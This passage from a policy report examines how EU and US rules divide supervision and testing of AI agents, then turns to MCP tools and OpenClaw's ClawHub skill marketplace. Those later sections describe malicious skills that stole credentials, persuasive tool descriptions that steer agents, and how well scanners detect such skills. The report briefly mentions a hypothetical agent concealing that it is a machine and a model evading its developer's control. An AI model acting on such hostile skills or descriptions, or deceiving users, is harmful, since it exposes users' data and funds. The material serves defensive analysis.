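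Some of the procedure is still unsettled. In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how companies may see the evidence against them and how long it has to impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

### The argument over exclusive supervision

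Several member states disliked the proposal. In comments the Council of the EU collected in February 2026, Germany accepted central supervision of the large platforms and of systems from companies whose models pose systemic risk. But it objected that the rule would "arbitrarily" assign supervision based on who developed the model rather than how risky the system was. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office to cross-border cases. Ireland urged caution until there had been time to judge how a similar division of powers was working under the Digital Services Act.

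The Netherlands worried that the AI Office would lack expertise in some fields, and that its remit would grow as smaller organisations learned to develop general-purpose models. It also warned that if the AI Office decided not to supervise a case, national authorities could not step in, even when they suspected a breach. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, had raised much the same concern, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

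The EDPS supervises AI systems that EU institutions use. EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to use the binding part of the law to separate its role from the AI Office's. The amended Article 75 contains no exception for these systems, although a recital confirms that the EDPS still supervises them.

Poland feared that companies would set up separate but fully dependent legal entities to avoid the same-provider test. The draft already extended the test to providers in the same "undertaking", but Italy and Czechia complained that the term was undefined. Italy suggested "group" if lawmakers meant all companies under common economic control. The final law kept "undertaking" without defining it, so a joint venture between a model developer and an integrator could still cause a dispute.

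Austria thought it unacceptable for the AI Office to supervise police forces, border authorities or courts, which might well develop their own models and agents. It argued that these bodies need a politically independent supervisor and that the AI Office is not one. This objection had more success. The February draft, the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), made exceptions only for regulated products and critical infrastructure. By 6 March, the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026) had extended the exceptions to law enforcement, border and judicial authorities and to financial institutions.

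Parliament's draft also contained exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the law took effect on 27 July. The test for supervision still depended on who developed the model, but the member states had won several exceptions, and deployers outside the provider's group stayed under national supervision, as the Netherlands had wanted.

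### When one authority needs another

A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request. The request has to name the provider, describe the facts and identify the rules it may have broken. The AI Office then has four months to reply that it will use its powers or to explain why it won't.

This addresses only part of the Dutch objection. The AI Office can no longer ignore a well-founded request, but if it refuses, the case doesn't return to the national authority. The AI Office also has four months just to decide whether to act, which is a long wait if an agent is harming people. It can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, but the national authority has no right to insist on this.

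The AI Office can also help national authorities. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk agent and can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, despite having made all appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. This means the AI Office decides what the investigator sees, although the investigator may know more about the agent.

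Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. If the AI Office supervises the system, it receives the report and must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Portugal had asked how this would work when an incident happens in a different country. The final text doesn't expressly require the AI Office to inform the authority in the country where the incident happened. For example, if a developer based in Ireland sold a hiring agent supervised by the AI Office, and the agent discriminated against applicants in Portugal, the developer would report to the AI Office, which would then inform the Irish authority.

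The AI Office also arranges the assessment when a high-risk system it supervises needs an outside check before sale. The original proposal allowed the Commission to do this work itself. Spain objected that the Commission could become less independent as a supervisor if it also assessed the systems it supervised. Under the final law, the Commission must give the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf at the provider's expense.

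Few agents are likely to need this procedure. The same-provider rule does not cover regulated products, and among the Act's listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to the Council of the EU's February draft.

The AI Office must notify the national authority for the market concerned before banning, restricting or recalling a system, but it doesn't need that authority's consent.

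### One agent under three supervisors

Suppose the clinics want an agent that answers patients' messages and books appointments. It introduces itself as Anna from the front desk and never tells patients they are writing to a machine, which would probably breach the Act's transparency rules. The model, tools, scaffold and permissions are the same in each of the following cases.

In the first case, Company A trains the model and also builds and sells the agent. The AI Office supervises A in both roles. If patients complain to their national authority, the authority can investigate only the clinics on its own, but it can ask the AI Office to look into A's conduct.

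In the second case, Company C, which is unrelated to A, builds the same agent on A's model. A national authority supervises C. It might find that C's prompt instructed the model to identify itself as a machine, but that the model sometimes failed to do so. The authority would then want information from A, but the 30-day route is only for high-risk systems, and an agent that books appointments is unlikely to be one. The authority could instead ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers. According to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, such a request has to be necessary and proportionate.

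In the third case, A again builds both the model and the agent, but puts the agent inside a home heart monitor that it sells as a medical device. The exception for regulated products applies, so supervision of the agent moves from the AI Office to a national authority, normally the one that oversees medical devices. If the AI had a safety function that made it high-risk, the notified body assessing the monitor would also check compliance with the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment.

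| Case | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the agent's provider | Supervisor of the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builds the model and the agent | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| C builds the agent on A's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| A builds both and puts the agent in a medical device | AI Office | National authority, normally the one for medical devices | National authority |

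Patients receive the same messages from Anna in all three cases. If A bought C, the second case would become the first without any change to the agent, and the AI Office would take over supervision. If C then replaced A's model with one from an outside company, supervision would return to the national authority.

The hypothetical prescription agent would very probably count as a medical device in the EU because it makes decisions about treatment. National authorities would then supervise it, even if one company had built all of it, unless that company had put it on a very large platform.

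### What follows from assigning by ownership

Under the European test, an authority usually needs to know only who developed the model, who developed the system and whether the companies belong to the same group. These facts are far easier to establish than which part of a product contributes most, the question in the FDA's test for combination products. A company can usually predict which authority will supervise its agent before it builds anything.

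Under the rule, one authority also supervises both layers when a single company controls them. If A's agent misleads patients, the AI Office can examine the model's training and the agent's prompts without asking another regulator for help. It can also order A to fix whichever layer caused the problem.

But this help comes where it is least needed, because A can already see both layers. When the parts come from different companies, nobody can see all the layers, and the rule divides supervision as well. C's national authority has to get information about the model through the AI Office, much as C has to get it from A.

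Germany's complaint about risk is also justified. An agent that sorts job applicants can do the same harm whether or not its provider trained the model. The exceptions for infrastructure and justice take account of what a system is for, but there are no such exceptions for hiring and education. A national authority with years of experience in handling workplace discrimination may therefore have to leave supervision of a hiring agent's provider to the AI Office. The amended Act promises the AI Office adequate resources, but these are subject to the normal EU budget procedure, so the office may not get enough specialists for every field.

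An agent's tools do not affect the result of the same-provider test. Even if Company B's drug database caused most of an agent's errors, the same authority would supervise the agent. The scaffold matters only because its author is usually the provider of the system.

The test will also be harder to apply to some agents. Many agents let the customer choose between models from several companies, and Article 75 doesn't specify what happens if only one of those models comes from the agent's own provider. An integrator that retrains an open model heavily enough to become a model provider might also pass the same-provider test and come under the AI Office's supervision. The Netherlands expected the AI Office's remit to grow in this way.

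## How US authorities divide models from their uses outside medicine

Europe's Article 75 sets out who supervises the provider of an agent, though it can produce odd results. The United States has no general rule of that kind. Federal security officials and states such as California and New York watch frontier models (the most capable available), while regulators of banking and other industries watch how companies use AI. No one is responsible for choosing a lead authority when an agent both runs on a frontier model and does regulated work such as approving loans.

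### Federal access to frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gives security officials a way to examine powerful models early, although it opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

President Trump's executive order requires officials to develop classified benchmarks of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A participating developer lets the government use such a model for up to 30 days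 before other trusted partners receive it, and helps choose those partners.

So the government examines a model, not a configured agent. Its testers probably have to give the model some tools, but the resulting label applies to the model and doesn't depend on what a customer later connects to it. A model that is poor at hacking would stay below the threshold even if thousands of companies let it move money.

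The order calls this framework voluntary and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. But the Commerce Department already had export controls, and it used them that same month. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market on 12 June. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July.

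An export control applies to a model regardless of what people have built on it. A company whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model at short notice and run a configuration it had not tested, even if the agent only answered questions about parking permits.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default.

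The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether participating developers could also share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, which need access to models to test them.

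Secrecy also makes the tests less useful to integrators. Morrison Foerster says officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but that leaves out a bank that builds on the model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order has a workable structure and that its flaw is that compliance is voluntary. Mandatory compliance would make the rules more predictable for developers, who have faced what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", but it wouldn't produce a test of any agent that a customer uses.

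### What California and New York ask of developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

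The Act lets the developer choose its tests and pass marks, but the state's attorney general can enforce the developer's promises by seeking up to $1 million for a violation. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

"Catastrophic" here refers only to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and that happens in certain ways. These include, for example, a model helping someone make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or committing a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight. Legislators evidently had agents in mind when they wrote about unsupervised theft. But the definition would not cover an agent that wrongly refused loans to 10,000 people.

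New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises New York's state-chartered banks, so one department will deal with both the developers of frontier models and some of the lenders that use them. But the Act does not require the new office to examine the lenders' agents, so any benefit from having both under one department will depend on whether the two groups of staff talk to each other.

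Neither law requires an integrator to test anything, because writing prompts and connecting tools doesn't make a company a frontier developer. Under SB 53, retraining somebody else's model doesn't either, unless the company itself uses computing power above the threshold. California does require frontier developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, so a bank might learn that the developer advises against using the model for credit decisions.

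### Why a bank answers for a model it bought

For decades, banks have used statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, and they often buy these models from other companies. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it.

The guidance treated a purchased model much like one the bank had built. The bank was supposed to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, limitations and test results, and check that the model suited its own customers. It also had to monitor the results and plan for the vendor ending support. In effect, the deployer was the lead evaluator, and it could use its buying power to get information. A vendor of credit scores that refused to explain its product would lose its main customers, but a foundation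 model developer has little need for the business of any one bank or medical device maker.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls validation of vendor products, whether by the bank's own staff or outsiders, important to managing risk. The bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, although the vendor may keep its code and data secret. If the bank customises the model, it should justify and evaluate the changes.

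Some of the guidance would suit agents fairly well. Under it, banks should consider the combined risk of models that interact or rely on the same assumptions. Models should also face "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are skilled, independent and influential enough to get a model changed. This separates reviewing the tests from running them.

But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Much of a scaffold would fall outside the guidance anyway, because it defines a model as something that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

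The guidance is also weak where it does apply. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank just for not complying. They can still act if a bank breaks the law or if its risk management is poor enough to be an unsafe or unsound practice.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the footnote doesn't exempt AI tools from banks' general duty to manage risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the guidance leaves bankers to work out the hard parts themselves, especially for agents. The bank is responsible for the agent, but the guidance doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI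 "in the near future".

### What bank examiners may ask

By June, without waiting for the answers, regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

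The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to AI in general, because an executive order this autumn adopted "super intelligence" as the government's name for it. The framework itself, OCC (2026), says that it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest.

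The framework lets a bank classify an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it to act, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Permissions are therefore central, as they are in the FDA's proposed risk grid for medical AI, and a regulator who looked only at the model would miss them.

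Under the framework described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent can do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may do this before launching the agent and again after a material change. Checks may need adapting if a third party continuously updates the underlying model. The amount and independence of testing may depend on the stakes.

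The word "may" is deliberate. The framework sets no standards for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank that hardly tests its agent can therefore say it has broken no rule in the document, though it would be unwise to ignore the questions its examiner is likely to ask.

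### Federal standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could supply some of the missing tests. In February 2026 its center CAISI, which ran the hijacking experiments, began a program on agents (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The program involves supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols for agents, and researching agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

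NIST doesn't license products or inspect companies, and the initiative doesn't require anyone to test. Industry is expected to lead in writing the standards, and companies would presumably run most of the tests too. The initiative's three lines of work don't specify how to divide testing among model developers, integrators and deployers. CAISI tests some agents itself, but for research, not to approve a particular company's configuration.

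The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also asked for evidence on securing agents and planned listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early, because the standards may later influence procurement requirements and supervision. For instance, an OCC examiner could ask why a bank hadn't used a well-known NIST test, even though the standard is voluntary.

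### One loan application

Suppose a national bank with $80 billion in assets offers personal loans through an agent that a software company built on another company's frontier model. The agent can get an applicant's history from a credit bureau and an estimate of their default risk from a third vendor's scoring model. The bank lets it approve or refuse loans of up to $20,000 without human review.

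An applicant asks for a $15,000 loan and uploads a payslip for $1,900. She is paid every two weeks, so her monthly pay is about $4,117 (26 × $1,900 ÷ 12). The payslip doesn't state the period clearly, and the agent enters $1,900 as her monthly income. The scoring model gives a poor score, which is correct for the figures it received. The agent refuses the loan and writes to tell her that her income is too low.

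The federal benchmarks would test whether the frontier model can hack, and the developer's assessments under SB 53 would cover catastrophic risks. Neither would check whether the agent reads payslips correctly. The bank would validate the scoring model under the April guidance, but the model would pass if the bank tested it on past applications in which staff had entered the income correctly. The mistake happens before the scoring model runs, in the part of the agent that the guidance excludes.

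Consumer law does apply to the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, and requires them to give a refused applicant the specific reasons if she asks. She may notice from the bank's letter that it has her income wrong, and can then complain. This check is useful, but it works only after the refusal and only if she recognises the error. The letter may accurately state why the agent refused her even though the income figure is wrong.

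| What could be tested | Closest rule | Who must test it |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier model's hacking ability | June 2026 executive order | Nobody, on paper |
| The frontier model's catastrophic risks | SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | A large developer, by methods it chooses |
| The scoring model | April 2026 guidance | Nobody in general, though the guidance expects the bank to validate it |
| How the agent reads payslips | OCC's framework for examiners | Nobody |
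| The whole agent on realistic applications | OCC's framework for examiners | Nobody |

Federal credit rules impose a specific duty to test the scoring model in one narrow case. A lender may count an applicant's age in a score only if the scoring system is statistically sound, which includes validating it periodically. Regulators haven't written a similar duty for the agent built around the score.

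The bank would take a risk by skipping the tests, even if no rule requires them. If thousands of applicants were wrongly refused, examiners might well call the bank's controls unsafe, and the bank would want records showing that it had been careful. The software company has less to worry about, because the bank's regulators deal mainly with the bank. It would test whatever its contract with the bank required.

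An agent's supervisor can also change with the lender's charter, much as it can change in Europe when one company buys another. If an online lender without a bank charter used exactly the same configuration, the OCC's examiners would never see it. At a state-chartered bank, examiners might use the state regulators' questions instead.

### Sector regulators or a single assigning body

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' AI operates safely. He is a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, so he knows the tools well but may be inclined to trust them.

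The lending example supports him in one respect, because finding the payslip error requires knowing how people are paid and what a loan file should contain. A bank examiner knows this and can demand the files, whereas a security agency with classified hacking benchmarks would have no reason to look. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets federal banking agencies examine some of the companies that perform services for banks. That might cover the software company, but it is less clear that it would extend to the model developer, which may have no contract with the bank.

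Relying on sector regulators is a problem because they can decline to cover AI agents. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. State attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Each sector would also have to learn about the same few models separately. Bank, insurance and hospital regulators might all ask one developer how often its model misreads documents, and might get three different answers or none.

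A single assigning body could be quite small because, like the FDA's Office of Combination Products, it wouldn't have to test anything. A company would describe its agent, and the body would name a lead regulator by a deadline and say which other agencies had to help. For the lending agent, it could name the OCC and have CAISI advise on the model. The body would be most useful for an agent that crosses sectors, such as one that explains treatment options to hospital patients and then arranges loans to pay for them.

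The comparison with the FDA fails because an assigning body couldn't give an agency a power that Congress hadn't. The FDA's centers belong to one agency, and the center that leads on a combination product can require evidence before the product goes on sale. The OCC and the FDA work under different statutes. The OCC is already the obvious lead for a national bank's lending agent, but it doesn't require anyone to test how the agent reads a payslip, so formally assigning the agent to it would change little for the applicant.

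## Third-party tools and skill marketplaces

The bank's loan agent had a fixed set of tools, so a tester could have tried all of them. Users of many other agents can connect new tools or install add-ons from strangers, even long after testing has ended. The laws and guidance on drugs, banks and AI models barely apply to the people who write these additions.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

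Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of technical rules that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The tool's supplier runs a server, and the agent's scaffold communicates with it. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the scaffold first requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the form of input it accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The scaffold passes these details to the model, which can then request any of the tools through the usual control loop.

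The integrator doesn't have to write code for each particular tool, and the server can change its list of tools later. If Company B rewrote the description of its drug lookup on Monday, the prescription agent could act on the new text on Tuesday, even though Company C had changed nothing.

MCP recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. An agent that sends renewals straight to the pharmacy wouldn't follow this recommendation. The protocol also lets a server mark a result as an error and explain it, so that the model can correct its request and retry. B could have returned such an error for unknown drug names and prevented the apixaban failure, but MCP doesn't stop a supplier from returning an empty list instead.

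### Why a tool's description needs testing

An agent's model reads a tool's description and acts on it, so *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) treats the description and input format as instructions that shape behaviour. With ordinary software, a misleading manual may confuse a programmer but doesn't change what the program does. If two of an agent's tools have vague, overlapping descriptions, the agent may call the wrong one or skip a step it needs.

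*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested the effect of editing only the descriptions of tools. Some edits made GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model use a tool up to ten times as often. The effect may be smaller in newer models, but *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which examined 10,831 MCP servers, also found a large effect. When several servers offered the same function, agents picked the one with a well-written description 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

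A supplier that wants more business has a reason to write persuasive descriptions, whether or not its tool is the best one. Descriptions can also be wrong by accident. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) cautions that a mismatch between description and code may come from neglected documentation. The agent may make the same mistake in either case, so a tester has to treat a new description as a new configuration, even if the code is the same.

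### OpenClaw and its marketplace

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can enter commands, change files and use the internet. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warned that unless users isolate the agent, a security failure could affect essentially their entire system. According to NVIDIA's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization*, 100,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub by January 2026, and 250,000 had by March.

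Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with programs for it to run. A skill works inside the agent with the agent's own privileges, whereas an MCP tool usually runs on its supplier's server. Most users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, published in November.

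At the start of 2026, anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, which didn't verify publishers' identities. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. The skills looked like popular ones but stole passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

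Security companies' estimates of how many skills are malicious varied widely. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in February and found 341 (12 percent) to be malicious, while Snyk confirmed harmful content in 76 of 3,984 (2 percent), according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). The companies looked at different samples and probably counted differently. Experts can also disagree about the same skill. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study had classified as malicious and agreed with that classification for only 95.

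ClawHub could delete a skill and ban its publisher, but people who had installed it still had to replace their stolen passwords and cover any losses themselves. The audits counted listings, so they don't show how many people lost passwords or money.

### What ClawHub checks now

In February, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, which looks for known malware and uses a language model to summarise what the code does. ClawHub automatically approved skills that looked harmless, put warnings on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned every skill daily. OpenClaw's developers said this was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean scan didn't make a skill safe. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that the checks had not blocked, and OpenClaw then deleted them.

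ClawHub added a further step in June. Three scanners now examine each skill before it appears on the marketplace, and an AI agent called ClawScan uses their findings to rate it clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also publishes a card showing who published the skill, what it can do and where it came from, and checks these facts instead of relying on the publisher's description.

OpenClaw released scan results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan classified 206 as malicious and 25,504 (38 percent) as suspicious. The three scanners all flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged almost half of all the skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones.

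OpenClaw's explanation, that the scanners look for different things, is plausible because VirusTotal searches for malware and SkillSpector also looks for dangers such as excessive permissions. But the 206 are ClawScan's own verdicts, reached after it received the scanners' results, so they can't show how often ClawScan itself is wrong.

### How well scanners work

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they checked the labels on real skills themselves and used synthetic skills whose makers had built in an attack. They tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Most of the scanners can use a language model, and the choice of model changed the results considerably.

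| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 (used by ClawHub) | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 (used by ClawHub) | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

These figures are for single scanners, so ClawScan's combined verdict may be better. None of the marketplaces in the study used skill-vetter, the best overall performer. Anyone can download it from ClawHub, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends it, but it is itself a third-party skill that users would have to trust to check the others.

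Even a good scanner gives mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If 0.3 percent of skills are malicious, roughly the share ClawScan reported, then 10,000 skills would include 30 malicious ones. The scanner skill-vetter would catch about 28 of them, but it would also block about 628 of the 9,970 harmless skills, so around 96 percent of its warnings would be wrong. The real share of false alarms might be lower, because the test included some harmless skills that were unusually hard to judge. But SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8 percent of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues analysed, and users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

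Scanners raised many false alarms because they flagged sensitive actions regardless of their purpose. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an access key to the phone service that had issued the key. Scanners that used language models often missed malicious skills because they rated the harmful behaviour they detected as minor or gave it an innocent explanation. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address such errors, which improved its average score in eight of nine settings.

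Scanning a skill with skill-vetter, using Qwen3.6, cost about a tenth of a cent, so one pass over everything Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would cost about $100. Having people review thousands of false alarms would be the expensive part. Despite the low cost of scanning, SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, had no scanner in the study.

### A harmless skill in the prescription agent

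Malware scanners don't check whether a non-malicious skill suits a particular agent. Suppose C has tested the prescription agent thoroughly, and six months later a clinic manager installs a skill that makes messages easier to read. The skill instructs the agent to use short words and ask at most five questions. The agent has eight points to cover before each renewal, so it drops three, including the question about other medicines. As a result, it misses that the patient with the sore knee is taking Advil.

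| Party | What it could test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's author | Whether messages become easier to read | The needs of agents the author has never seen |
| The marketplace, at listing | Malicious content, and whether the skill matches its description | The eight points this agent must cover |
| Company C, integrator | The whole agent with the skill installed | Skills that the clinics add without telling C |
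| The clinics, deployer | Real conversations after installation | Rare errors, until they affect patients |

A scan by the model's supplier might not help either. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says the company's scan for Claude looks only for malicious skills, not for skills with unintended effects. The scan also excludes MCP servers and organisations with configurations for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If Company A's scan had the same limits, a clinic network that used such a configuration to protect patients' records would not get the scan.

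Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that skills can each pass an audit and still cause harm together. They want someone to test every combination of components that might be active at once. That is hardly possible, because an agent with 20 skills has 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations. It would be more realistic for C to rerun a standard set of patient cases whenever someone wants to add a skill.

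Hu and colleagues also explain why companies have little reason to do combined testing voluntarily. Everyone who uses the components benefits from the results, but whoever runs the tests pays for them. To divide responsibility after an incident, they would calculate each party's causal contribution:

contribution = probability of harm as events happened − probability of harm without that party's decision

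They would count a contribution only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In the example, the patient would have been safe if the author had set no limit on questions, if C had blocked new skills or if the clinics had tested the skill before installing it. These three contributions are about equal, so which of them count depends on foreseeability. The author of a general writing aid could hardly have foreseen a missed drug interaction, but C and the clinics could have.

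Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* reaches a similar conclusion about interacting agents. Nugteren argues that a company can't test its system with every other system it might interact with, so each party's responsibility should depend on what it can see. Model developers would disclose known problems and any interactions they hadn't tested, while system providers and deployers would do most of the testing in their own settings. Nugteren works for Microsoft AI, and this division would suit model developers, but it gives most of the testing to people who can see which skills an agent has.

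### Permissions, signatures and fixed versions

Limiting what a skill can access reduces the damage it can do, whether its author is malicious or careless. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, can isolate untrusted code from the rest of the computer, but users have to turn this protection on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register.

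Permission limits also need testing. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. In some, a limit didn't carry over from one step of a request to the next, or OpenClaw checked one action and then performed another. The developers have fixed all the problems they could act on. But no permission limit would stop the five-question skill, because the skill doesn't need access to anything.

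A digital signature lets a user confirm where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since. According to Novaknown, Microsoft's marketplace for its VS Code editor signs every extension, scans it for malware and can remove a bad one from users' computers, while Claude's add-ons have no signatures. But a signature would not reveal that a skill was harmful from the start.

Fixing the version deals more directly with changes after testing. According to Anthropic, when someone updates a skill in an organisation's shared Claude library, the new version goes through the same review as the original, and colleagues stay on the approved version until it passes. C can't fix the version of a tool that runs on B's server. It could save the tool's description and compare it with the current one every day, but it would not see a change in B's code.

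Even an unchanged skill can stop working if the agent around it changes. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that a redesign of OpenClaw broke many existing skills at once. A certificate for a skill would therefore need to specify which version of the agent it covers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty experts who met in Valencia in March left open when a single certification is enough and how duties change once someone connects an agent to new tools.

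### Volunteer authors

Many people write skills and tools in their spare time and give them away. If the law made them test their work in every agent that might use it, or pay for any harm, most would stop publishing. Large companies could afford the cost, so they might come to supply most of the tools. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source tools from its rule on written agreements with suppliers.

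Strict duties on authors would also do little to stop deliberate attacks, since people who publish password-stealing software are unlikely to file honest test reports. Verifying publishers' identities would make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but it would deter some honest authors who want to stay anonymous.

Marketplaces are better placed to do the basic checks. They can scan every skill cheaply and take over some of the documentation, as ClawHub does with its cards. But they don't always accept this responsibility. Novaknown reports that Anthropic "is not obligated to monitor" listings under its directory terms, and that its scanner is available only on a plan with at least 20 seats. Smaller companies have to read the code themselves, often without anyone qualified to do so.

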